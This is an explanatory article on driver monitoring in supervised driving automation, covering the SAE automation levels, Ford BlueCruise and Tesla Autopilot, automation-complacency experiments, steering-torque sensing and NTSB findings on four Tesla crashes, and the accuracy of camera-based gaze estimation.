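# Driver monitoring and attention logging in supervised driving automation

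## What must a driver do while the car steers itself?

Driver monitoring is the use of sensors and software in a car to judge whether the driver is paying attention to the road. It matters most in cars that steer and control their own speed but still need a person to watch the traffic and take over when the automation fails. These cars measure the force on the steering wheel or film the driver's face, and give a warning when the signal suggests the driver has stopped supervising. Some also store some of these measurements, which investigators can use after a crash to work out whether the driver was watching the road. The same problem arises wherever a person has to supervise an automated machine, such as a weapon system.

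### The levels of automation

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which SAE International, a standards organisation for the vehicle industry, launched in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, presents the scale as the industry's standard language. A Level 0 feature gives only warnings or momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. From Level 3 upwards the car drives itself. A Level 3 car does so under limited conditions and may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car is also limited in where and when it works, but it never asks the person to take over within those limits. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

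The important change in the driver's role comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, according to the chart in SAE Update (2022), the person behind the wheel is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". That person must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever needed for safety.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, uses the same definition. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how Ford's BlueCruise splits the work with the driver. BlueCruise keeps the car centred in its lane, holds the speed the driver has set, keeps a distance from the car in front and brakes for some obstacles. The driver must watch the surroundings, detect and respond to objects and events, and take over when the automation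 fails.

At Level 3 the system asks the driver to take over, but at Level 2 the driver may have to do so without a request. The NTSB examined 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Above 65 mph, their adaptive cruise control (which manages speed and distance) did not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking works separately, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. A driver approaching a stopped car at high speed at night could therefore get no help from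 the car even when it was working as designed.

### Hands-required and hands-free driving

Some Level 2 systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while others allow hands-free driving. BlueCruise has a mode for each, and the table lists the main differences between the two modes in the version that the NTSB examined.

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Any | Limited-access highways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail |
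| What the car checks | Force on the steering wheel, and gaze | Gaze |
| Highest cruise speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

To start either mode, the driver must look at the road ahead and apply some force to the wheel. In hands-required mode, a visual warning appears if the sensor detects no force for 15 seconds. In hands-free mode, the driver can let go of the wheel after activation but must still watch the road. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system automatically switches back to hands-required mode. An icon on the instrument panel shows which mode is active.

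Tesla's Autopilot was for years the best-known system that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It combined cruise control with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, while drivers had to stay ready to intervene, as Jacobs explains in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has*. Tesla stopped offering it on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026. California's regulators had argued that the name misled buyers into thinking the car could drive itself, according to Reuters' *Tesla Pivots to Full-Service Driving in US, Canada* (2026). Buyers in both countries who want automated steering now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles city streets, traffic lights and lane changes but is a Level 2 system despite its name.

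Germany's transport ministry objected to that name too, saying that the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible for the car. In October 2026 Tesla renamed its European product "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Later that month the company promised an unsupervised version in customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). For now, customers still have to supervise the car.

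General Motors has sold its hands-free system, Super Cruise, since 2017. More than 20 of its models now offer it, and the company says drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, according to the Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026). GM plans a version for 2028 that will let drivers look at a phone or watch a film, which Level 2 does not allow. About 750,000 vehicles in North America now have Super Cruise, according to InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM's Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe*.

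Ford released the hands-free form of BlueCruise in 2021 and is still extending it. In July 2026, the company was preparing an upgrade to widen the system's coverage for owners of 2024 F-150 pickups, according to *Ford is Planning Huge BlueCruise Update for Some F-150 Drivers* (Conway, 2026).

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Psychologists have two reasons to doubt that supervising a Level 2 car is easier than driving, even though the car does most of the physical work. One is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare and unpredictable signals the longer they keep watch. Researchers have found it in semi-automated train operation, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions, which all involve long stretches of monotony. The other is automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less because it has worked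 well so far. A long, smooth motorway trip creates the conditions for both, since the driver has to keep watch for a long time while the system works well.

The classic experiments on complacency come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand. Automation handled a third task, monitoring the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

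*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), details what appears to be the first of the two experiments. It had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block included 16 malfunctions, in which a pointer drifted away from the middle of one of four gauges. Normally a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

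Half the participants worked with automation of constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for some and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, the reliability switched between those two values every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that supervising it was part of the job.

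The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the people with constant automation caught fewer of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Detection in the variable group passed 80% after the fourth block, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The 1993 paper, which covers both experiments, reports that the constant group became substantially worse at about 20 minutes. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 study, and the constant group improved but never matched the variable group.

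Both groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable group did not monitor better by neglecting its other tasks. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults. The researchers' interpretation was that the software's consistent performance made participants less vigilant, because they formed an opinion of it early and saw nothing later to change it.

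In the 1993 paper, people monitored the automation very efficiently when that was their only task, and changes in its reliability had no effect. Although a Level 2 driver also has only one assigned task, drivers take up others, such as using a phone or checking the route on the navigation screen, and a car that steers itself makes this easier. The laboratory automation also failed far more often than a commercial driving system would. Even the more reliable version missed two faults every ten minutes, which regularly reminded participants to stay alert. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still do harm at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, though they had not tested that range.

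GM's customers use Super Cruise hands-free for 24 minutes on an average trip, according to company data in Auto.cz's *Vozy General Motors najely více než miliardu mil bez držení volantu*. The 20-minute figure comes from a desktop simulation and may not apply directly to the road, but the finding does not depend on unusually long periods of monitoring.

The NTSB has come to a similar view from its crash investigations. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes the driver of a Level 2 car as mainly a monitor of automation, and people as poor monitors. It counts both unintentional mind-wandering and deliberate misuse among the results of complacency. Mind-wandering may be harder for a sensor to detect than picking up a phone, because it need not involve any movement.

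### Hands, eyes, mind and response

Supervision requires a driver to watch the automated system, understand what it is doing and be ready to correct it. This state can be called "supervisory engagement". No instrument measures it directly, so carmakers use proxy measures, which are measurable signals that usually accompany it. A record of a driver's behaviour could be offered as evidence of four things: that the driver's hands were on the wheel, that their eyes were on the road, that their mind was on the task, and that they could have responded in time. Together, these come close to supervisory engagement.

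Nearly all of these signals come from two kinds of sensor. The older kind, in the steering system, measures steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel, which indicates whether the driver's hands are on it. The NTSB considers this an inadequate check on engagement. The newer kind is a camera facing the driver. In the Mach-E, it sits on top of the steering column, and its software uses head position and gaze to estimate where the driver is looking.

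Neither sensor directly measures attention. A driver who stares down the road while thinking about work may produce the same torque and gaze as one who is following the traffic closely. Fatigue and alcohol pose a similar problem. The NTSB notes that Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, but it doesn't work while the automation is steering.

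It is even harder to tell from a sensor whether a driver can respond in time, because that depends on the situation as well as the driver. At 70 mph a car covers about 100 feet every second, and a glance away that is harmless on an empty road can be fatal when there is a stopped car ahead. The ability to respond also depends on what the driver believes about the system. Before launching BlueCruise, Ford ran a trial with GM's Super Cruise as a benchmark. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80% of the participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed that the car could keep steering if the lane markings disappeared. A driver who believes this could be looking straight ahead and still react late. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers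 Push for More*, Ford said that it improved the graphics and warning messages before the product went on sale and has since found no sign of confusion among customers.

A driver who lacks one of the four may still be supervising very well. For example, a person using a hands-free system correctly has no hands on the wheel.

Monitoring means acting on a signal immediately, for example by sounding a chime when the driver has looked away for too long, while logging means storing the signal so that somebody can examine it later. A car can monitor a great deal and log very little. In the Mach-E, the software assesses the driver's gaze for as long as BlueCruise is on, but the NTSB found that the camera's own module stores data only after a trigger, such as a crash severe enough to activate the airbag module, hard braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking. It then keeps data from five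 seconds before the event to one second after it. The module therefore has no gaze record of an uneventful drive, though Ford also collects some driving data wirelessly, including warnings about the driver's hands and eyes.

Errors are also harder to recover from in logging than in warning the driver. If the software misses one glance at a phone, it may catch the next and warn the driver then. But if it wrongly judges a driver attentive in the last seconds before a crash, the mistake stays in the log. This happened in San Antonio in early 2024, when a Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a stopped car after its driver had repeatedly looked at the centre screen. It probably also happened in Philadelphia that year, when another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a stationary vehicle while its driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Both crashes were fatal, and the NTSB investigated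 them together.

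## What does a steering-torque sensor show, and why did crash investigators reject it?

A steering-torque sensor can indicate that the driver's hands are on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. Tesla's Autopilot relied on this signal in four crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2020. After investigating the first, the NTSB concluded that torque was a poor measure of a driver's engagement.

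### From a twist to a warning

Most modern cars already measure steering torque, because electric power steering depends on it. The steering column has an upper part that carries the wheel and a lower part that leads to the tyres. A thin steel rod, the torsion bar, joins the two. When the driver turns the wheel, the tyres resist and the bar twists slightly. A sensor measures the difference in angle between its two ends, and the torque follows from a simple formula:

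T = k × θ

Here k is the stiffness of the bar and θ is the angle of twist. If it takes 2 newton-metres to twist the bar by one degree, a twist of 0.1 degrees means a torque of 0.2 newton-metres. The power-steering software uses this torque to set how much the motor helps the driver.

When a Level 2 system steers, the motor turns the lower part of the column and the upper part follows. If nobody is touching the wheel, the torsion bar between the two parts hardly twists, because it only has to drag the wheel along. A hand that rests on the rim or resists its movement adds torque. The carmaker can therefore check for hands with software alone, which helps explain why the method was common. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists Teslas and models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that used it.

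The software compares the torque with a threshold because bumps in the road and the weight of the wheel also twist the bar a little. It misses drivers with a light grip if the threshold is too high, and can mistake a rough road for a hand if it is too low. Each time the torque exceeds the threshold, a timer resets to zero. Warnings begin if the timer reaches a limit.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes these warnings in the Tesla that crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018. When the car was following another vehicle at more than 45 mph on a divided highway, the first warning came after three minutes without detected force on the wheel. A white light flashed on the instrument panel, with a message telling the driver to apply light force. If the sensor still detected nothing, a warning sounded 15 seconds later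 and another 10 seconds after that. Five seconds later, the car sounded a continuous chime, turned on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane.

So a driver could go three and a half minutes, or almost four miles at 65 mph, without registering on the sensor before the car began to stop. Autosteer also switched off after three audible warnings within an hour and stayed off until the driver restarted the car.

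Steering torque restarted the timer, and so did changing the cruise speed, which Tesla's software treated as a sign that the driver was engaged with the system.

### When two hands cancel out

Torque has a direction, and this can make an attentive driver invisible to the sensor. Suppose a driver holds the wheel at nine o'clock and three o'clock, and each hand pulls gently downwards with a force of 2 newtons, about the weight of a 200-gram object. The rim is 0.18 metres from the centre of the wheel. Each hand produces a torque equal to its force times that distance:

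2 N × 0.18 m = 0.36 N m

The left hand twists the wheel anticlockwise and the right hand twists it clockwise, so the total torque is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. The sensor measures only this total, so it registers nothing.

If the driver takes the right hand off, the torque rises to 0.36 newton-metres. With an illustrative threshold of 0.3, the driver counts as present with one hand on the wheel but absent with two. Even if the two hands pull unequally, one with 3 newtons and the other with 2, the net torque is only 0.18 newton-metres, which is still below the threshold.

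In 2017 the NTSB wrote that the weight of the driver's hands was enough for the sensor to register. By 2020 Tesla had told the NTSB that the weight was often enough, but that the system sometimes missed a driver who was only touching the wheel lightly. A log entry showing no torque therefore doesn't prove that the driver's hands were off the wheel.

The opposite error also happens, because a driver can pull on the wheel while looking at a phone. Drivers can also fake the signal.

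Some carmakers use capacitive sensing, which detects touch instead of force. The rim of the wheel contains a conductive layer that acts as one plate of a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. The driver's hand acts as the other plate. The capacitance, or the amount of charge stored per volt, is roughly:

C = ε × A / d

In this formula, A is the area of the hand facing the layer, d is the distance between them, and ε depends on the material in between. A hand on the rim makes A large and d small, so the capacitance rises and the electronics detect the increase.

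With capacitive sensing, the direction of the force no longer matters. In the example above, the effects of the two hands would add instead of cancelling out, and a rim with separate zones could distinguish one hand from two. However, thick gloves weaken the signal by increasing d, and the carmaker has to fit a special wheel. Capacitive sensing is better than torque sensing at detecting whether the driver is holding the wheel, but no better at detecting whether the driver is looking at the road.

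### The four Tesla crashes

In all four crashes Autopilot was steering, and the driver neither braked nor steered to avoid the collision. The table shows what the cars recorded about the drivers' hands.

| Crash | Time with Autopilot on | Torque detected | Hands-off warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | 25 seconds (about 1%) | 7 visual, 6 of which led to a chime |
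| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Last 13 minutes 48 seconds without a break | 51 seconds of that stretch (about 6%) | Driver received alerts |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Over 75% of a 28-minute trip, including the last 19 minutes | About 66% of the time Autopilot was on | 2 visual, 1 of which led to a chime, in the last 19 minutes |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | About the last 10 seconds | Not in about the last 8 seconds | Too little time for the hands-off timer to run out |

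Near Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, killing the Tesla driver. The NTSB found that the sensor had detected torque on only seven occasions, for less than four seconds each time on average. The car had displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and the warnings never escalated to the second, louder chime. This suggests that the driver touched the wheel mainly to stop the warnings, but the totals alone do not prove it.

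The Williston car was also slow to warn its driver. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes, depending on conditions such as whether a vehicle was ahead. At lower speeds, it came only when the car was taking a fairly sharp curve. At one point the sensor detected no hands for nearly six minutes.

The driver's last action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. If his software worked like the later version in the Mountain View car, this restarted the timer. The action shows that he was awake and using the controls, but not that he was watching the road afterwards. The NTSB found that he could have seen the truck in time to act and concluded that he was inattentive, but it could not determine why.

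In Culver City, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in a freeway carpool lane, where a fire engine was stopped diagonally with its emergency lights on. After the vehicle ahead moved out of the way, the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The driver reported no injuries. A forward collision warning came only 0.49 seconds before impact, according to the Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019).

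The sensor data show only that the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of the final stretch, although the trade magazine FenderBender (2019) reported that his hands were off the wheel for the rest of it. His hands probably were off the wheel for much of that time, since he told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel.

In the Mountain View crash, by contrast, the sensor detected the driver's hands for most of the trip. He was driving a Model X to work on a highway he used several times a week. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the gore, the triangle of pavement between a highway and an exit lane. It then stopped tracking the vehicle ahead and began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph. The car hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died in hospital.

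The NTSB found that the car had given no hands-off warnings in the 15 minutes before the crash, although the sensor had several times detected no hands for more than ten seconds. In the last minute, the sensor detected torque 57% of the time. It detected none from about six seconds before impact, when the car steered into the gore.

Meanwhile, a strategy game was open on the driver's phone. The phone had used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute over the last 11.5 minutes, and online games typically use about 200. While he slept, it had used less than one kilobyte a minute. The records could not show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed, but the NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

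The Delray Beach crash resembled the one at Williston. A truck pulled out across a highway, and a Model 3 hit the trailer and went underneath, killing the driver. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the car did not detect his hands for roughly the last eight seconds. Tesla had shortened its warning intervals by then, but even at 90 mph the first warning for undetected hands normally came after ten seconds, so the monitoring could not have helped him, however accurate the sensor was.

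### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

In its Williston report, the NTSB objected to using steering torque to monitor attention because supervising a Level 2 car is mainly a visual task. A driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, the traffic or the automation, so the touch gives little indication of where the driver's attention is. The NTSB called steering torque "a poor surrogate means of determining the automated vehicle driver's degree of engagement". In 2020 it used a stronger word, "ineffective".

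The Williston report also criticised how Autopilot responded to the sensor's signal. At Williston the sensor showed fairly accurately that the driver hardly ever held the wheel, but the car let him carry on for minutes at a time and restarted the timer after each brief touch. Tesla could have fixed much of this without changing the sensor, by shortening the timer and switching Autopilot off after a few warnings.

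Those changes would have done less at Mountain View. A shorter timer would have produced more warnings during the trip, but probably none in the six seconds before impact. The sensor also detected the driver's hands for about two-thirds of the trip, even though he was probably playing a game during it. This is much better evidence that torque itself is a poor measure, although the NTSB had reached that conclusion six months before the crash. It isn't conclusive, because nobody can match each second of torque with what the driver was looking at.

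A lack of torque is also weak evidence of inattention, since a driver can supervise well with no hands on the wheel. In the Tesla crashes, the drivers' failure to brake or steer was stronger evidence than the missing torque. At Mountain View, for example, the driver had a clear view of the barrier for nearly four seconds but did not brake or steer away.

The NTSB also argued that hands-off timers are too slow to prevent most crashes. It cited the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which had found that drivers had less than three seconds to notice and react in most of the crashes it examined. At 90 mph, a car travels a quarter of a mile in the ten seconds before Tesla's first warning. A timer can discourage drivers from letting go of the wheel for long periods, but it will usually miss a brief lapse that leads to a crash.

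Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, worried about the last step, in which the car stops if the driver never responds. In a statement attached to the NTSB report on Williston, he pointed out that a car stopped in a fast lane is itself a hazard. The NTSB had investigated many interstate crashes in which vehicles ran into slow or stopped traffic, often despite warning signs for roadworks. No such signs would warn other drivers of a Tesla that had stopped because its driver was unresponsive.

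### Tesla's reply and recommendation H-17-42

As a result of the Williston investigation, the NTSB issued recommendation H-17-42, asking Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo to find more effective ways of sensing a driver's engagement and to alert drivers who were not engaged. The NTSB cannot order companies to follow its recommendations. By February 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not officially responded, and the NTSB changed the recommendation's status for Tesla to "Open—Unacceptable Response". The NTSB also asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring.

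In the meantime, Tesla had mostly changed the timer. In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, it released software that gave the first warning after two minutes above 45 mph, or three if there was a vehicle ahead. The update also disabled Autosteer after three warnings. The Williston driver had triggered six chimes in one trip, so if he had driven the same way under the new rule, he would have lost Autosteer well before the crash.

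In June 2018, after the Mountain View crash, Tesla made the time before the first warning depend on speed, with 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. The car also warned the driver immediately if it detected no hands on the wheel and either unusual lane lines or neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. This addressed the kind of error that had taken the Model X into the gore, but the NTSB did not know whether it would have prevented the crash.

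The sensor allowed shorter intervals. European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds at most, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe were designed to comply.

Tesla was less willing to replace the torque sensor with a camera. In May 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the company had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, not because of its cost. His post included no test results. GM's Super Cruise already used a camera to track the driver's head position, and Tesla later began monitoring drivers with a cabin camera.

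After the Culver City report, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot and that its data showed they were safer with the system than without assistance. It added that the car repeatedly reminded drivers to pay attention and blocked them from using Autopilot if they ignored the warnings.

The first claim does not answer the NTSB's objection. Drivers use Autopilot largely on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, so a simple comparison makes the system look safer than it is. Even a fair comparison would measure Autopilot's overall safety, not whether torque can identify an inattentive driver. The second claim is accurate but covers only drivers who ignore warnings, and the Mountain View driver received none in the 15 minutes before the crash.

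### What torque can still show

Steering torque can still show that a driver has stopped responding. A driver who has fainted or fallen asleep won't answer the warnings, and the car will eventually stop. A driver who takes hold of the wheel after a chime has at least heard it and can still move. The time between the chime and the torque roughly indicates how quickly the driver can respond to a warning, which may differ from how quickly they would notice a hazard on their own.

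A long record can also reveal a habit. One minute without torque proves little, because the driver may be holding the wheel lightly or with balanced hands. But this is unlikely to explain 37 minutes with only 25 seconds of torque, especially when the warnings kept coming. The NTSB treated this pattern as evidence that the Williston driver relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits.

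Torque is most informative when the driver overrides the automation. The NTSB examined a month of data from the Mountain View driver's commutes and found two earlier mornings, 27 February and 19 March, when Autosteer had turned the car left in what appeared to be the same area. Both times the sensor detected his hands, and he steered back right within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median again.

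A correction like this is much better evidence of supervision than a hand resting on the wheel, because the driver had to notice that the car was going the wrong way and act in time. But it shows that he was supervising for only a few seconds of the journey. His phone's logs show that he also had the game running during his commute on 19 March, four days before the crash.

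## How does a camera work out where the driver is looking?

Unlike a torque sensor, a driver-facing camera can estimate where the driver is looking. Software finds the face in the image, works out which way the head is facing, measures the direction of the eyes relative to the head, and matches the result to a part of the cabin. An error at any step affects the final estimate.

### From a picture to a direction

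The camera has to work at night without dazzling the driver, so these systems commonly light the face with infrared LEDs, which the camera's sensor can detect but people can barely see.

In each frame, the software looks for a face and then for landmarks, which are recognisable points such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the eyelids and the tip of the nose. It then searches for the position and rotation of a three-dimensional face model that line up the model's points with those in the picture. This gives the head pose, which is where the head is and how far it turns sideways, nods, or leans towards a shoulder.

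Head pose alone is a rough guide to gaze, because the eyes also move within the head. If a driver's head turns 20° to the right while the eyes point 10° to the left of the nose, the driver is looking 10° to the right of straight ahead. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues noted in *What Do You See in Vehicle?* (2024) that people tend to move only their eyes to look at targets within 20° of straight ahead. A system that tracked only the head would miss many of these glances.

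The older way to measure the eyes uses the pupil and the corneal reflection. The cornea, the clear curved front of the eye, reflects each infrared LED as a small bright spot. The review *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) calls these spots glints. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the picture while the glint stays almost still, so the gap between them indicates how far the eye has turned. For a turn of θ, the gap changes by roughly:

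s = 4.2 mm × sin θ

The pupil is typically 4.2 mm from the centre of the cornea's curve, so a 4° turn of the eye changes the gap between the pupil and the reflection on the cornea by only 0.3 mm. If the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 50 cm at the driver's face, each pixel spans about 0.4 mm, so the software has to measure a change of less than one pixel.

This method must also be calibrated for each person, because the line of sight is offset from the middle of the pupil by an angle, often around 5°, that varies between people. Researchers measure the offset by asking the person to look at several known points. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this calibration and the special hardware have limited the method's use in ordinary driving.

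A newer method, appearance-based gaze estimation, uses a neural network to estimate gaze direction directly from a picture of the face. Developers train the network on many pictures of people looking at known points. This method has become the more common one partly because it can work with a simple camera and little computing power (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026, *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*). Some of these networks still use head pose. For example, Cao and colleagues' network divides the face into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, extracts visual features from them, and adjusts those features according to the angle of the head.

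### From a direction to a zone

The gaze direction is a line from the driver's face into the cabin. If the software has the positions of the windshield, mirrors and screens relative to the camera, it can calculate which of them the line hits. It then assigns the line to a gaze zone, a predefined region of the car. The zones in Ford's BlueCruise include the windshield, the upper and lower parts of the centre console, the instrument cluster, the front side windows and the footwells. Only looking at the windshield zone counts as attentive, so the software classifies a driver who checks the next lane through a side window as looking away from the road.

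A small error in the angle can move the estimated gaze point by several centimetres. On a surface that directly faces the driver, the shift is:

x = d × tan ε

In this formula, d is the distance to the surface and ε is the error in the angle. The NTSB gives 4.1° as the maximum error of the Mach-E's gaze tracking. In its test car, the lower edge of the windshield zone was 36 inches from the driver's eyes:

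36 in × tan 4.1° = 2.6 in

An error of 6.6 cm can go in any direction, so the estimated point could fall anywhere in a circle about 13 cm across. A windshield slopes away from the driver, which stretches the circle further.

The dashboard is closer, about 60 cm from the driver according to *Model-Based 3D Gaze Estimation Using a TOF Camera*. At that distance, an error of 4.1° shifts the estimated gaze point by 4.3 cm. This is enough to confuse two icons on a centre screen, but probably not the middle of the screen with the windshield. Carmakers can therefore get useful results from large zones even when the software cannot pinpoint the gaze, though glances near a zone's border remain hard to classify.

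NTSB investigators checked one such border in a parked Mach-E. They placed four markers between 2.6 and 3 inches above and below the lower edge of the windshield zone, just beyond the expected error, and asked a stand-in driver to look at each one. When his hands were empty, the software assigned his gaze to the correct zone for all four markers, but it counted looking at a phone in his line of sight as looking at the windshield. This was a very small test, with one person in a stationary car, but it suggests that the system can distinguish a look at the windshield from a look at the instruments in good conditions.

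Gaze is harder to classify when the zones are smaller. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to sort gaze into nine zones, and it reached an average precision of 81.8%. It scored 97% for the left-side mirror and 90% for the left side of the windshield, but only 42% for the rear-view mirror. The rear-view mirror is small and surrounded by the windshield, which probably explains much of the difference. This limits what a log can show about how well the driver is supervising, because checking that mirror is part of watching the traffic.

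The software may also produce a confidence value, which estimates how reliable its result is. A hand in front of one eye, for example, should lower this value. The Mach-E's module records a confidence value on a five-point scale when it classifies whether the driver is distracted. But a poorly calibrated system can make the same error in every frame and still report high confidence.

The tracker sometimes loses the driver's head and returns no valid gaze. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) addresses this problem by predicting the missing values. A predicted value in a log is not an observation of the driver, and a gap does not show whether the driver was attentive or distracted.

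### Accuracy in the laboratory and in cars

Researchers measure accuracy by asking people to look at known points and calculating the average angle between the true and estimated gaze directions. In laboratory tests, people usually sit 30 to 90 cm from a screen, according to *A Comprehensive Framework for Eye Tracking*. Measuring accuracy is much harder on the road, because researchers cannot easily know what a driver is looking at.

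Engel and Flohr (2026), in *From Laboratory to Road*, had a driver say aloud which vehicle he was looking at and fix his eyes on its license plate. They used eye-tracking glasses, which film the eyes from close up, and checked 41 such moments by hand. Cheng and colleagues instead put an infrared driver-monitoring camera behind a car's steering wheel and asked 125 people to look at numbered stickers around the cabin. The simulator experiment *Driving with Central Visual Field Loss II* tested a commercial tracker with two infrared cameras. Cao and colleagues used three public collections of face pictures unrelated to driving.

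The table lists the average errors, and how far each would shift the gaze point on a surface 60 cm away.

| Setting | Average error | Shift at 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Two general collections of face pictures | 4.06° and 4.23° | 4.3 and 4.4 cm |
| Third general collection, taken outdoors | 10.52° | 11.1 cm |
| Driving simulator, looking straight ahead | 0.86° | 0.9 cm |
| Driving simulator, looking 35° to the side | 4.7° | 4.9 cm |
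| Real car, looking at stickers | 6.71° | 7.1 cm |
| Real car, looking at stickers through sunglasses | 16.41° | 17.7 cm |
| Moving car, eye-tracking glasses | 4.58° | 4.8 cm |
| Moving car, eye-tracking glasses after correction | 1.10° | 1.2 cm |

A tracker can be much less accurate in use than its manufacturer claims. The maker of the simulator's tracker claimed an accuracy of 0.5° over a wide range of gaze angles, but the error was nearly ten times that when people looked 35° to the side.

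The test by Cheng and colleagues is the closest to what a driver-monitoring camera does. Even with the best of the eight networks they compared, only half the estimates were within 6° of the true direction, and nearly a third were off by more than 8°. The participants also held their gaze on each sticker for three seconds, which is easier to measure than a quick glance in traffic. The Mach-E's much lower maximum of 4.1° can't be fairly compared with these errors because the cameras and test conditions differ too much.

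Most of the error in Engel and Flohr's study was a constant offset. When the driver looked at fixed points indoors, the glasses were wrong by about 4° on average, but repeated measurements typically varied by only about 0.3°. Engel and Flohr estimated the offset from the indoor recordings and subtracted it from the road data, which improved all 41 measurements. Driver-monitoring software could in principle learn a similar correction for each driver, but the offset changed between sessions, and the study had only one driver.

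### Sunglasses, sunlight and different faces

Sunglasses reduced accuracy the most in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. All eight networks had average errors between 15° and 21° when people wore them, because dark lenses can hide the eyes, leaving the software to rely on the head. Some lenses let infrared light through, so the effect depends on the pair. Clear glasses made almost no difference to the best network, raising its error from 6.63° to 6.77°. Masks raised it from 6.57° to 7.44° by hiding landmarks on the lower face.

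Sunlight can be harder to handle than darkness. It contains a lot of infrared, so a low sun can overpower the LEDs or create bright reflections in a driver's glasses. Tesla warns in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, a page of its owner's manual, that sunrise, sunset, tunnels and flickering light can interfere with its system, as can hats, scarves, cosmetics, unusual seating positions and vision in only one eye.

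Darkness causes less trouble if the camera has its own light, but the pupil still widens and its centre can shift slightly. The software may mistake this shift for eye movement. Engel and Flohr found that changes in brightness increased the scatter of their measurements by 40 to 50%. Cheng and colleagues took pictures outdoors between 9 am and 7 pm, and others in a garage, so their results do not settle how well such cameras work on an unlit road at night.

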